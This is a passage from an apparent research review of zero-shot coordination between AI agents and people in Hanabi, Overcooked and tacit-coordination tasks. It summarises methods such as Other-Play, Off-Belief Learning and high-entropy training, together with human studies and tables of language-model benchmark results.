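A small game from the same paper shows the difference. Alice sees a pet, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. She can switch a light on or off with no penalty, show Bob the pet for a penalty of 3, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob then gains 10 for guessing the pet correctly, loses 10 for guessing wrongly, or gains 1 for not guessing. Alice and Bob can earn 10 if they both take "on" to mean cat and "off" to mean dog, or both take the reverse. But if they follow opposite codes, they lose 10, so strangers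 who use these codes average 0.

Off-Belief Learning starts with Alice using the light at random. Bob therefore learns nothing from the light, and a guess is worth 0 on average, so he takes the 1. Alice can do better by showing him the pet, which earns 10 − 3 = 7. A pair with a shared code would earn more, but two strangers can each work out this strategy.

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original fourth-level agents scored 24.10 in self-play and 23.76 in cross-play in two-player Hanabi. The extra levels take time to train, and a single run of the paper's own six-level version took more than 240 hours on one graphics processor.

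### Playing with people

Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club to each play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. Teams kept their points even if they lost all three lives. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. The published rules score such games as zero, so under those rules the averages could not have been higher than 13.75 and 3.75.

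Unlike some self-play agents, the one in this test did well in cross-play, averaging 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. People still did badly with it, an early sign that a good cross-play score can come from habits that related agents share and people don't.

A good score also does not guarantee that people will like playing with an agent. Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, had people play with the rule-based SmartBot and with an Other-Play agent. The teams scored about the same, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) suggests that this is probably because programmers build rule-based agents around the way people play.

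Learned agents have since become more popular with human players. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) reports a study in which 241 people each played four games with one agent and four with another, without knowing which agents they were. They could press a button whenever a partner's move seemed questionable. Agents based on Off-Belief Learning received some of the highest ratings for teamwork, so the earlier preference for rule-based partners does not mean that people dislike learned agents in general. People did not reliably prefer the agents that scored higher with other kinds of agent.

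Experiments with people are slow and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built artificial stand-ins for human players in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. They trained neural networks to imitate almost 150,000 games from the website hanab.live, then improved them through self-play, with a penalty for straying from the human style. The two-player stand-ins chose the same move as the human player 63% of the time, and the three-player ones about 44%. Other researchers can test an agent through a web service in 1,000 games, each scored 0 if the players lose all three lives. They cannot download the stand-ins, which makes it harder to tune an agent to them.

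| Agent playing with the stand-ins | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Another stand-in | 22.76 | 20.86 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 21.04 | – |
| Agent trained to suit an imitation of 3,079 human games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with a description of the human conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1, without it | 5.43 | 14.38 |
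| Direct imitation of the 3,079 games | 2.12 | 3.31 |

Off-Belief Learning came within two points of the stand-ins' own score without using any human games. People on hanab.live follow an elaborate set of written conventions that the agent was never given, so this result is good evidence that the agent's own conventions make sense to outsiders.

Three mistakes reduce a score to 0, so an average can hide many failed games. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before answering, had a median of 0 in the two-player game even with the conventions in its prompt. Its mean was 9.91, so at least half of its games ended in 0 and the others must have averaged nearly 20 or more. The model often understood its partner well enough to play a good game but could not reliably avoid making three mistakes. It played only 100 games, so its figures are less certain than the others.

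The stand-ins are still not people, and Dizdarević and colleagues write that the ultimate test would be to have people play with them directly. The stand-ins also represent only one community with a shared rulebook. The two-player games that the team released average 23.37 points, while *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* gives an average of 17 for human pairs on the same site. Part of this gap may come from selection, because the lowest score among the released games is 13, so none of them ended in failure. An agent that matches the average of 17 would still be well below the average of the released games.

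### Ordinary self-play catches up

Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning both assume that ordinary self-play will produce private codes unless something prevents it. Two results from 2025 suggest that whether self-play produces such codes depends on the training setup.

Most Hanabi agents receive the game as a long string of bits, and swapping two colours or adding a player changes much of it. In *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025) instead described the situation in words and had a small language model process the text. Their agent, R3D2, learned by plain self-play, but in two-player games it did about as well with separately trained copies as with itself. The researchers think this is because two situations that differ only in their colours have almost the same description, so the agent treats them alike without anyone specifying the symmetries.

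A version that read text but chose from a fixed list of actions did worse in cross-play than R3D2, which also reads its possible actions as text. That design lets R3D2 play in teams of two to five, and agents trained with different team sizes could play together. R3D2 also worked well with Off-Belief Learning agents, which is a harder test than playing with other R3D2 agents.

The second result concerns randomness. Many learning methods pay agents a small bonus for keeping their choices unpredictable, so that they go on exploring. The bonus is a coefficient α times the entropy of the agent's choice, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. Forkel and colleagues found that a much larger α than usual removes most private codes. They explain the idea with this game, in which both players receive the payoff shown:

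| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **B** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **C** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In self-play, both players learn to choose A or both learn to choose B, for a payoff of 2. When players from separate runs are paired, they get 2 half the time and −2 half the time, for an average of 0. They could have had 1 for certain by choosing C. If a partner chooses A with probability *p* and B with probability *q*, choosing A is worth 1 + *p* − 3*q* on average, so it beats C only if the partner chooses A more than three times as often as B. A low bonus lets a chance preference for A grow past that point, while a high bonus keeps A and B almost equally likely, so C remains the better choice. After training, each player always takes its most probable action, which removes the leftover randomness.

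They proved a general version for idealised learning, in which the agent stores separate probabilities for every possible history and improves them in infinitely small steps. For every Dec-POMDP there is a level of α above which learning always ends at the same policy, wherever it starts, and that policy treats symmetric options alike. An earlier version of the theorem also covered learning in noisy steps of ordinary size, but they found a mistake in that part of the proof and now offer the claim as a conjecture. Real agents use neural networks and learn in noisy steps, so the evidence that the method works for them comes from experiments.

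| Players | Low bonus: self-play | Low bonus: cross-play | High bonus: self-play | High bonus: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The low bonus is an α of 0.01, and the high bonus is 0.05, or 0.08 with five players. The learning method is otherwise standard independent PPO. A different network design raised the five-player cross-play score to 23.59. With two players, the high bonus did better than Off-Belief Learning and took a fraction of the training time. In Overcooked, cross-play scores sometimes kept improving up to an α of 0.50, whereas earlier work had used at most 0.1.

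The method failed in Yokai, a cooperative game that researchers have proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. Self-play and cross-play scores matched only when α was so high that the agents could no longer learn to play well. The game with the pet shows how this can happen. If Bob always guesses, Alice scores more by showing him the pet than by ending the game, but only if he is right more than 70% of the time. If showing the pet takes 8 points off the score instead of 3, he has to be right more than 95% of the time. A bonus large enough to stop the players from inventing a code also makes Bob guess wrong too often for that, so Alice learns to end the game for 1 point, although showing the pet to a reliable Bob would earn 2. High entropy can therefore rule out good plans that need precise execution along with arbitrary plans.

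### How strange are the strangers?

A cross-play score of 24.45 beside a self-play score of 24.48 leaves almost no room for improvement, but it does not show that the agents can play with anybody. Their partners in these tests learned with the same algorithm, usually the same code, and differ mainly in the random seed used in training. Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* that such agents may have implicit knowledge of one another, so cross-play between seeds is not a rigorous test.

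Wolski and colleagues examined part of this objection in 2026. To imitate designers who share a method but write their own programs, they created 22 implementations of Other-Play that differed in details such as the network, the learning-rate schedule and the starting weights. They trained eight agents with each, then discarded 11 implementations whose agents played poorly even in self-play. The remaining agents scored an average of 4.89 with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from different ones, so these details evidently made little difference.

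The experiment tested only Other-Play, and in Yokai rather than Hanabi, so it does not show whether the high-entropy results are equally robust. Some evidence on this comes from Forkel and colleagues, whose Hanabi agents were almost perfectly compatible across different values of α, as long as the values were high and close together. Agents whose networks had no memory of earlier turns needed a much higher α than the others to become compatible. So two designers who agreed only to "use a lot of entropy" might still build incompatible agents.

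All of these partners also share a training method, which real strangers may not. This can matter a great deal, as it did for the self-play agent that scored 20.99 with other seeds and 9.15 with people. Two-player cross-play between seeds can still expose a bad method, but it no longer helps much in predicting which good method would cope best with an outsider. Pairing agents trained by different methods, as Sudhakar and colleagues did, or pairing agents with the human stand-ins is more informative. Testing the high-entropy agents with the stand-ins would be particularly useful, since nothing in those agents' training refers to people.

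Most of these tests also leave out adaptation. Bard and colleagues originally recommended letting an agent watch ten games played by its future teammates before joining them, which would reward the agent for working out their conventions. An agent in zero-shot coordination has no such chance, so it could score perfectly and still be unable to learn a new partner's habits.

### Language models at the table

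Language models come to Hanabi with knowledge that other agents lack. They have read about the game and about how people give hints, and nobody has trained them together to develop a private code. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 models in teams of two to five, with ten games per team size. Each team consisted of separate copies of one model, and a team that lost all its lives kept its points. There were three conditions, named after characters in the Sherlock Holmes stories:

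- In Watson, the model saw the state of the game, its teammates' cards, and what hints had directly told each player.
- In Sherlock, it also received a list of what every card could still be, advice on strategy, and instructions to estimate probabilities step by step.
- In Mycroft, it had to keep track of what everyone knew by itself, using notes that it wrote on one turn and received back on the next.

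Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 generally scored above 13 in the Watson condition, while non-reasoning models generally scored below 10. The additional help in Sherlock raised the scores of most reasoning models, by nearly 3 points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 0.6 for OpenAI's o4-mini. It lowered the scores of every non-reasoning model except Mistral Medium 3, by about 4 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The non-reasoning models followed simple instructions such as "always play the safe move" but became confused when asked to calculate probabilities.

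Scores mostly fell as teams grew, though less steeply than for many agents trained specifically for Hanabi. In the Sherlock condition, xAI's Grok-3-mini had the highest average score with three players (18.0) and four (17.4), and was within half a point of the best model with two and five. The researchers also collected 80,699 scores that people had logged on the website BoardGameGeek. The best models were at about the 25th percentile of these human scores.

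Keeping track of the game was a large part of the difficulty. Scores were lower in Mycroft than in Sherlock, by about 3.7 points for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.1 for Grok-3-mini and 1.2 for OpenAI's o3. The researchers had o4-mini grade some of the notes against the true state of the game on a scale from 0 to 1. Grok-3-mini's notes scored 0.46 and o4-mini's own scored 0.25. Two-player teams usually have the easiest task, but they did worse than teams of three or four for every model except o3. The researchers attribute this mainly to tracking errors, which do more harm when there are only two players.

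Ramesh and colleagues tested cross-play with only one pair of models. In Mycroft, teams of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 and teams of o4-mini 11.3, and o4-mini teams with one Grok-3-mini member scored in between. The researchers contrast this with the collapse of reinforcement learning agents in cross-play, but that comparison relies on results from 2020, and both R3D2 and the high-entropy agents have since avoided such a collapse. The two models, which come from different companies, did not seem to hinder each other. They may have learned similar conventions from the same public writing about the game, or they may have used so few that little could clash, which would also help explain why they scored well below 20.

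Ramesh and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, and scores had been rising quickly. Sudhakar and colleagues found that GPT-4 lost all its lives in every test game after playing cards worth at most about 3 points, while o3-mini averaged 12 points with a detailed prompt. Newer models may well do better. But the improvement would help answer whether miscoordination declines as models become more capable only if it appeared in mixed teams as well as among copies of the same model.

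Training can also greatly improve a weak model. Reinforcement learning raised the score of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from about 4.8 to 12.3 in the Sherlock condition, within about 3 points of o4-mini. The training data were about 6,000 examples of o3's play, in which another model had rated the possible moves.

The same training helped in a different game of pure common interest. Ten agents each choose a number, without seeing the others' choices or knowing how many players there are, and try to make the total equal a hidden target. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. The model's teams won about 61% of games before the training and 72% after it. The model may have learned something general about acting together, but improvements in other skills could also explain the gain. It got better at answering questions about long texts, by up to 6.4 percentage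 points, and slightly better at following instructions, and either skill would help in the guessing game. Training a second copy on a single-player game of similar length would show how much of the gain comes from training with partners.

### Telling the skills apart

Good Hanabi players rely heavily on inference. Dizdarević and colleagues measured how much players knew from hints about the cards they played, counting colour and rank as one fact each. In two-player games on hanab.live, players knew an average of 44% of these facts, or less than one fact per card. They regularly play cards that their hints did not literally identify, and they score above 23 in the released games. Hanabi therefore tests whether players can track what others believe, choose signals with those beliefs in mind, and share enough conventions to interpret the signals.

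A low score does not show which of these abilities a model lacks, or whether it failed for another reason. Ramesh and colleagues saw models try to play a green 5 on a stack that had reached only 2, reasoning that this would add three points, although the prompt explained that cards must go in order. That mistake loses a life, just as misreading a hint does. Other models gave their answers in the wrong format. Counting cards matters too, since a player who forgets that both green 2s are in the discard pile may keep a green 3 that nobody can play.

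Evaluators can remove some of these complications. The standard Hanabi software gives agents all the information from past hints, because Bard and colleagues considered remembering it an uninteresting distraction for human players. Comparing Sherlock with Mycroft gives a rough measure of how much worse a model plays when it has to track the game itself. The gap between self-play and cross-play is informative only if a model plays well enough in self-play for a difference to appear.

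None of these comparisons isolates Bob's inference about his red card. An evaluator could test it by giving a model that one position, with all the literal deductions supplied, and asking how likely the card is to be a 1. The evaluator would then replace Cara's blue 1 with a useless card and ask again. Ann would have had less reason to hint at anything else, so her hint to Bob would be weaker evidence that his card is a 1. A model that takes into account why its partner chose a hint should therefore become less confident, while a model that has only learned to play whatever card a hint points at would give the same answer both times.

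## Overcooked: dividing work and adapting to a partner

In the research version of the video game Overcooked, two cooks both see the whole kitchen, so they need to communicate less than Hanabi players do. They still have to divide the work, keep out of each other's way and adjust when a partner does something unexpected. Researchers have used the game for years to test whether trained agents can cooperate with people, but a 2025 critique questioned how much of its difficulty comes from coordination.

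### Five kitchens

Carroll, Shah and colleagues built the simplified game for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and take it to a serving counter. Both receive 20 points for each delivery, whoever makes it, so this is a pure common-interest game. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or use whatever is in front of them.

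| Kitchen | Intended challenge |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Avoiding collisions in a small shared space |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Giving each job to the cook who is better placed to do it |
| Coordination Ring | Travelling around a loop without blocking each other |
| Forced Coordination | Working together when neither cook can make and serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Noticing that it is quicker to pass onions over a counter than to carry them around it |

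Carroll and colleagues expected self-play to prepare agents less well for cooperation than for competition. If an agent plans for a perfect opponent in a zero-sum game, the opponent's mistakes can only help it. In one of their examples, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7 because the human errs. In a similar game with common payoffs, the human's error leaves the agent with 1 point instead of the 8 it aimed for.

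To test this, they recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and used half of the recordings to train a model that imitates human play. Some agents learned with this model as their partner, while others learned only with copies of themselves or with a population of other learning agents. They trained a second imitation model, the human proxy, on the other half of the recordings and used it for testing. Agents trained with copies of themselves scored very well when paired with each other, but with the proxy they struggled to do even as well as the first imitation model did. Agents trained with the first imitation model did much better with the proxy.

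The team then had 60 people each play all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agents that had trained with the imitation model did best in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. Their advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy, perhaps because people adapt. In Cramped Room, for example, players learned to stand clear of a self-play agent that always took the same route to deliver its soup.

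Many of the failures looked like clashes between conventions. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually relied on everyone moving in one direction during a given part of the task, and they kept colliding with their human partner until the human gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, the agents used only the top pot and would wait there for help while their partner filled the bottom one.

Carroll and colleagues also considered whether the imitation model helped only because it behaves more randomly than a self-play agent and so exposed its partner to a wider variety of situations. They thought this unlikely, partly because agents trained with a population also failed, but they proposed checking it by training one agent on many different kitchens.

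### Learning with good and bad cooks

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried to get the same benefit without recording anyone. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 agents separately in self-play. It saves a copy of each agent before training, when it reaches half its final reward, and when training ends. A new agent then learns to work with all 96 copies. Because the copies no longer change, the new agent has to adapt to them.

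In a study with 114 people, teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent made more deliveries on average than teams with any other type of agent, including agents that had learned from human recordings. People also preferred it as a partner. It used both pots about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

The less skilled versions were essential. The table shows the average deliveries per game with and without them in the training population.

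| Partner in the test | All three versions | Finished agents only |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agent | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The 32 finished agents already had whatever different conventions their separate training produced. If conventions were the main difficulty, adding clumsy partners should not have more than doubled the score with the human proxy. The gain may come partly from learning to do more of the work when a partner is slow, which is a teamwork skill, and partly from encountering stranger situations. For example, people stood still for much of the game, which a self-play agent's partner rarely does.

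A population like this also lacks partners who want something other than the highest score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes more moves than onion soup. All the training partners therefore made onion soup, and the Fictitious Co-Play agent spoiled the soup of a person who wanted to cook with tomatoes. This is no longer a game of pure common interest, because the person cares about something the shared score doesn't measure.

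### The Button Game

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues argue in *OvercookedV2* that Overcooked is unsuitable as a benchmark for zero-shot coordination. They point out that agents can do worse in cross-play than in self-play because some training runs produced poor strategies or because the agents follow incompatible conventions. But an agent may also fail because its new partner's harmless habits lead to situations the agent never saw in training.

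They illustrate the last possibility with the Button Game, a variant of the game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice presses one of *N* buttons, numbered from 0. Button *a* lights bulb 2*a* if the pet is a cat and bulb 2*a* + 1 if it is a dog. If she presses button 3, Bob sees bulb 6 for a cat and bulb 7 for a dog. An even number always means a cat, so Alice and Bob don't need to agree on a code beforehand. They gain 10 points if he guesses correctly and lose 10 if he doesn't.

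Ten pairs that trained in self-play guessed perfectly with their own partners but failed with others. If Alice always presses button 3 in training, Bob learns what bulbs 6 and 7 mean but nothing about the other bulbs. A Bob that trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every Alice. The original pairs' cross-play scores look just like the result of incompatible codes, although the game doesn't require a code.

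### Starting in the middle of a stranger's game

To find out how much of Overcooked is like this, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents in ordinary self-play and ten more with varied starting positions. The second method works as follows:

1. Let every possible pair of the ten agents play together, and save every tenth state of the game.
2. Train each agent in self-play, but start each game from a randomly chosen saved state.
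3. Repeat the process, for ten rounds in total.

An agent might start with plates scattered over unusual counters, where two other agents left them. Its partner is always a copy of itself, so different agents cannot develop a convention by training together. The total amount of training is the same as in ordinary self-play.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play score | Cross-play | Gap | Varied starts: self-play score | Cross-play | Gap |
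|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

The first two kitchens already had almost no gap between self-play and cross-play scores. In Forced Coordination, varied starts removed nearly all of the gap, which is strong evidence that unfamiliar situations were the main problem there. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, cross-play scores more than doubled and no pair failed completely any more, but mixed pairs still scored about a quarter less than agents playing with themselves. The conclusion that Overcooked is unsuitable is therefore better supported for some kitchens than for others.

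Some of the remaining gap in Coordination Ring may come from unequal skill. With varied starts, some agents found a strategy worth around 300 points, while others stayed at 200 to 220. Six agents at 300 and four at 215 would average 266, close to the reported 269. If every mixed pair did only as well as its weaker member, the gap would be about 23 points, so unequal skill probably doesn't explain the whole 71-point gap.

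The experiment may also make unfamiliar situations look more important than they are. All ten agents drew their starting states from the same pool, which could have led them to form similar habits even though they never trained together. That pool also came from games among the same ten agents that were later tested together. A stricter test would pair these agents with agents from a second group that had built its own pool.

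### Many kitchens, many partners

The experiment Carroll and colleagues proposed is another way to separate the two explanations. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained agents in self-play on many different computer-generated kitchens. If conventions came only from a narrow range of experience, these agents should have behaved alike.

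In one corner of Coordination Ring, some agents holding an onion set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. Two cooks going opposite ways around the narrow loop will block each other. In Counter Circuit, some agents carried an onion to the left, while others preferred to move up or use the pot above them. This difference may do less harm, since a partner who sees which pot is filling up can work around it.

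A simpler task in the same paper isolates the problem. Two agents on a grid earn a reward only when they stand on the same one of two goals, which makes the task a spatial version of the matching game. Agents that had trained in self-play with many goal positions coped well with new positions but did much worse with new partners, because training on varied positions had not taught them which goal a stranger would choose. When both the positions and the partner were new, they earned about half as much as agents that had also trained with a varied population.

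The combined method trains a population of agents across many kitchens, then trains a new agent with that population, including its less skilled versions. The new agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which encourages it to anticipate its partner's moves. In a study with 73 people, it scored higher than all five alternatives in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, two kitchens it had never trained in.

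Zhang and colleagues found that this agent adjusted its work to its partner's ability. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it put an onion in the nearest pot when working with a fully trained partner, which could be expected to add another. With a poorly trained partner, it tended to take the onion to the upper pot, where it could complete a soup alone. Adapting to a partner in this way is more demanding than continuing to play sensibly in an unfamiliar kitchen.

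### Hidden recipes

Gessler and colleagues also designed a harder game, OvercookedV2. Each cook in their tests sees only two cells in every direction and starts in a random place. The correct recipe varies, and only a cook near an indicator can see it. A correct delivery earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. Because of this penalty, a cook that ignores its partner and alternates between the two possible recipes earns 0 on average instead of making a profit.

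There are three types of kitchen, each in two versions:

- Grounded Coordination is a longer version of the game with the pet. The cook who knows the recipe can pay to press a button that shows it to the other, or use a free code, such as leaving a particular ingredient on the counter.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was correct. They have to work out a code during the game.
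- In Demo Cook, there is neither a button nor feedback. The informed cook can show what is needed by putting the first ingredient in the pot.

Suppose Alice steps left to signal one recipe and right to signal the other, and the pair makes ten deliveries. They earn 200 points if Bob reads her signals correctly and lose 200 if he reads them backwards, so strangers with fixed codes average 0. If Bob instead reverses his reading after the first mistake, mismatched pairs earn 160 and the average rises to 180. But if Alice also reverses her code, they are still mismatched, so two strangers who both know how to adapt must settle which of them will change.

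Gessler and colleagues trained agents with four methods, including Other-Play, which shuffled the ingredients' labels. The first column gives ordinary agents' self-play scores, and the other columns give cross-play scores.

| Kitchen | Self-play score, ordinary agents | Cross-play: ordinary | Varied starts | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
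| Grounded Coordination, ring | 164 | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | 194 | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook, wide | about 180 | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

In the first four kitchens, ordinary agents scored below zero with unfamiliar partners because they delivered the wrong soup. Varied starts did not raise any of those scores above zero. Fictitious Co-Play did best in these kitchens, but its agents scored only 35 to 95 even in self-play. It used a population of eight agents, compared with 32 in the original study. The team did not test Off-Belief Learning, which they expected to do well in Grounded Coordination.

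Demo Cook is a less clear case. In its simple version, varied starts raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112 and reduced the gap from 138 to 54. The gap shrank by a slightly larger proportion than in Counter Circuit, so the objection to the original game applies to this new kitchen too.

### When the partner is out of sight

A limited view makes coordination harder even if both cooks know the recipe. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies what an agent should do when its partner walks out of view. Its method, PIP, trains the agent to estimate where the partner is now, where it will go and which actions it is likely to take, immediately and over a longer period.

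The location estimate combines the partner's actual path with the places the partner could have reached since the agent last saw it. The actual path is available only during training, to correct the agent's estimates, and during play the agent relies on its own observations. PIP also improves the simulated partners the agent trains with. It first learns to distinguish styles of play from both cooks' combined views, then trains a second model to recognise those styles from one view.

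In a version of Counter Circuit where each cook saw a 5 × 5 area, agents using PIP averaged 402 points with unfamiliar partners, compared with 350 and 326 for two earlier methods. Yang and colleagues ran more detailed tests in a similar game about making burritos. In an open kitchen, the basic agent scored 163, better simulated partners raised this to 182, and adding the predictions of location and behaviour raised it to 249. When they stopped a trained agent from using its predictions, its score fell most with the partners that spent the most time out of view. PIP also did best in a study with 66 people.

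PIP's gain nearly disappeared in the burrito game's version of Forced Coordination, where it scored 25.4 and the best alternative scored 24.0, a difference well within the margin of error. Its largest proportional gain was in a ring-shaped kitchen, where a partner has few places to go and is easier to predict. These tests measure prediction more than agreement on a code, because neither cook has a secret recipe to communicate.

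### Language models in the kitchen

*LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) tested language models in Overcooked, Hanabi and two chase games. In Overcooked, the model chose a task such as fetching an onion, and a separate program turned it into individual steps. The test therefore emphasized dividing the work over moving through a crowded room.

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo, had no training in the game but outscored reinforcement-learning agents in three of the five kitchens. The table shows its scores when paired with a copy of itself and with the human proxy. The last column has two scores because the model played once from each starting position.

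| Kitchen | With a copy | With the human proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 173 | 160, 160 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 260 | 180, 200 |
| Coordination Ring | 140 | 160, 140 |
| Forced Coordination | 180 | 120, 80 |
| Counter Circuit | 160 | 140, 100 |

Agashe and colleagues conclude that such agents are robust to unfamiliar partners. The Coordination Ring results support this, but in Forced Coordination the score fell by a third from one position and by more than half from the other. Weak play by the proxy may explain much of the drop. Carroll and colleagues had found that their imitation models played poorly in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, and the other agents scored at most 77 with the proxy in Forced Coordination.

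The same model averaged only 13.3 points in Hanabi, where specialised agents score about 24. Agashe and colleagues attribute the contrast with Overcooked to Hanabi requiring more reasoning about a partner's beliefs. They also wrote 198 multiple-choice questions about difficult moments in the four games. GPT-4-turbo correctly answered more than 80% of the questions about the state of the game, but fewer than 40% of those about the team's best next action. It still did well in Overcooked, which suggests that the next useful job in these kitchens is usually obvious.

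*Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds on Forced Coordination to make cooperation unavoidable. Two copies of a model work in separate areas with different equipment and share only a counter. One copy has the recipe and must tell the other what to do. The benchmark has 30 tasks at six levels of difficulty, and harder tasks require more joint steps. A pair fails if it takes more than one and a half times as long as necessary.

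| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 86% | 68% | 34% | 2% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88% | 76% | 56% | 22% | 4% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78% | 64% | 14% | 8% | 0% | 0% |

Ten people performed almost perfectly at every level. Most of the larger models were better at carrying out a request than at making the right one, and a wrong request usually led to a wrong response.

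This result seems to come from models losing track of where they were in a long procedure, which would also hurt a cook who worked alone, rather than from poor teamwork. Models usually got the first joint step of a task right and made more mistakes on later ones, even when the recipe spelled out each action. In a follow-up experiment, researchers moved a later step to the beginning, and the models did much better at it.

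Both benchmarks include only models from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The rearranged recipes remain a useful check for newer models. Neither benchmark pairs models from different developers in these kitchens, so the results don't show whether such models would divide the work in compatible ways.

### Choosing a kitchen

The five original kitchens differ enough that an average over all of them is hard to interpret.

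| Kitchen | Most likely reason for failing with a stranger |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages | Unfamiliar situations, or a habit that trained agents share and people don't |
| Forced Coordination | Unfamiliar situations |
| Counter Circuit | Unfamiliar situations, with some clashes over how to divide the work |
| Coordination Ring | Both, with the clearest evidence of incompatible conventions |
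| Grounded Coordination, Test-Time Protocol | Incompatible codes |
| Demo Cook | Misreading a partner's actions, and unfamiliar situations |

Some researchers already choose kitchens selectively. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) describes a study in which 40 people played only in Counter Circuit and in a kitchen where the cooks can prepare two dishes, because these allow the widest range of strategies. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played in Coordination Ring. The convention an agent had learned in ordinary self-play suited only half of the situations in which conventions mattered, so people's behaviour there varies in ways an agent has to accommodate.

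The kitchens without a gap are still useful for testing robustness. When Gessler and colleagues played with earlier agents in Cramped Room and left plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or repeatedly picked up an onion and put it down. Whatever the cause, an agent that does this is a bad partner for a person. Gessler and colleagues accept that the original game can be challenging when partners vary widely in skill and strategy, as people do. They object to treating a low score there as evidence that two agents have incompatible conventions.

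## Language models that must coordinate without communicating

Language models that answer a question once, at the same time and without messages, can't watch each other and recover from a clash as two cooks in Overcooked can. Copies of one model may give matching answers simply because they share a habit, but the same habit makes coordination harder when they need to do different things.

### Questions first put to people

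Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models the questions that Bardsley and colleagues had used in Amsterdam and Nottingham. There are 14 questions from each city. One from Nottingham offers Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening, each worth 10 points. The models received one of three instructions:

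- pick an option and earn its points
- guess which option another language model chose
- coordinate with another language model, so that both earn the points if they choose the same option

The team asked each question 90 times, 30 times in each of three random orders. They measured agreement by multiplying the coordination index by the number of options. Random choice scores about 1, and perfect agreement on one of five options scores 5.

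| City and group | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, people | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Amsterdam, three Llama models | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| Amsterdam, two Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, people | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Nottingham, three Llama models | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Nottingham, two Qwen models | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

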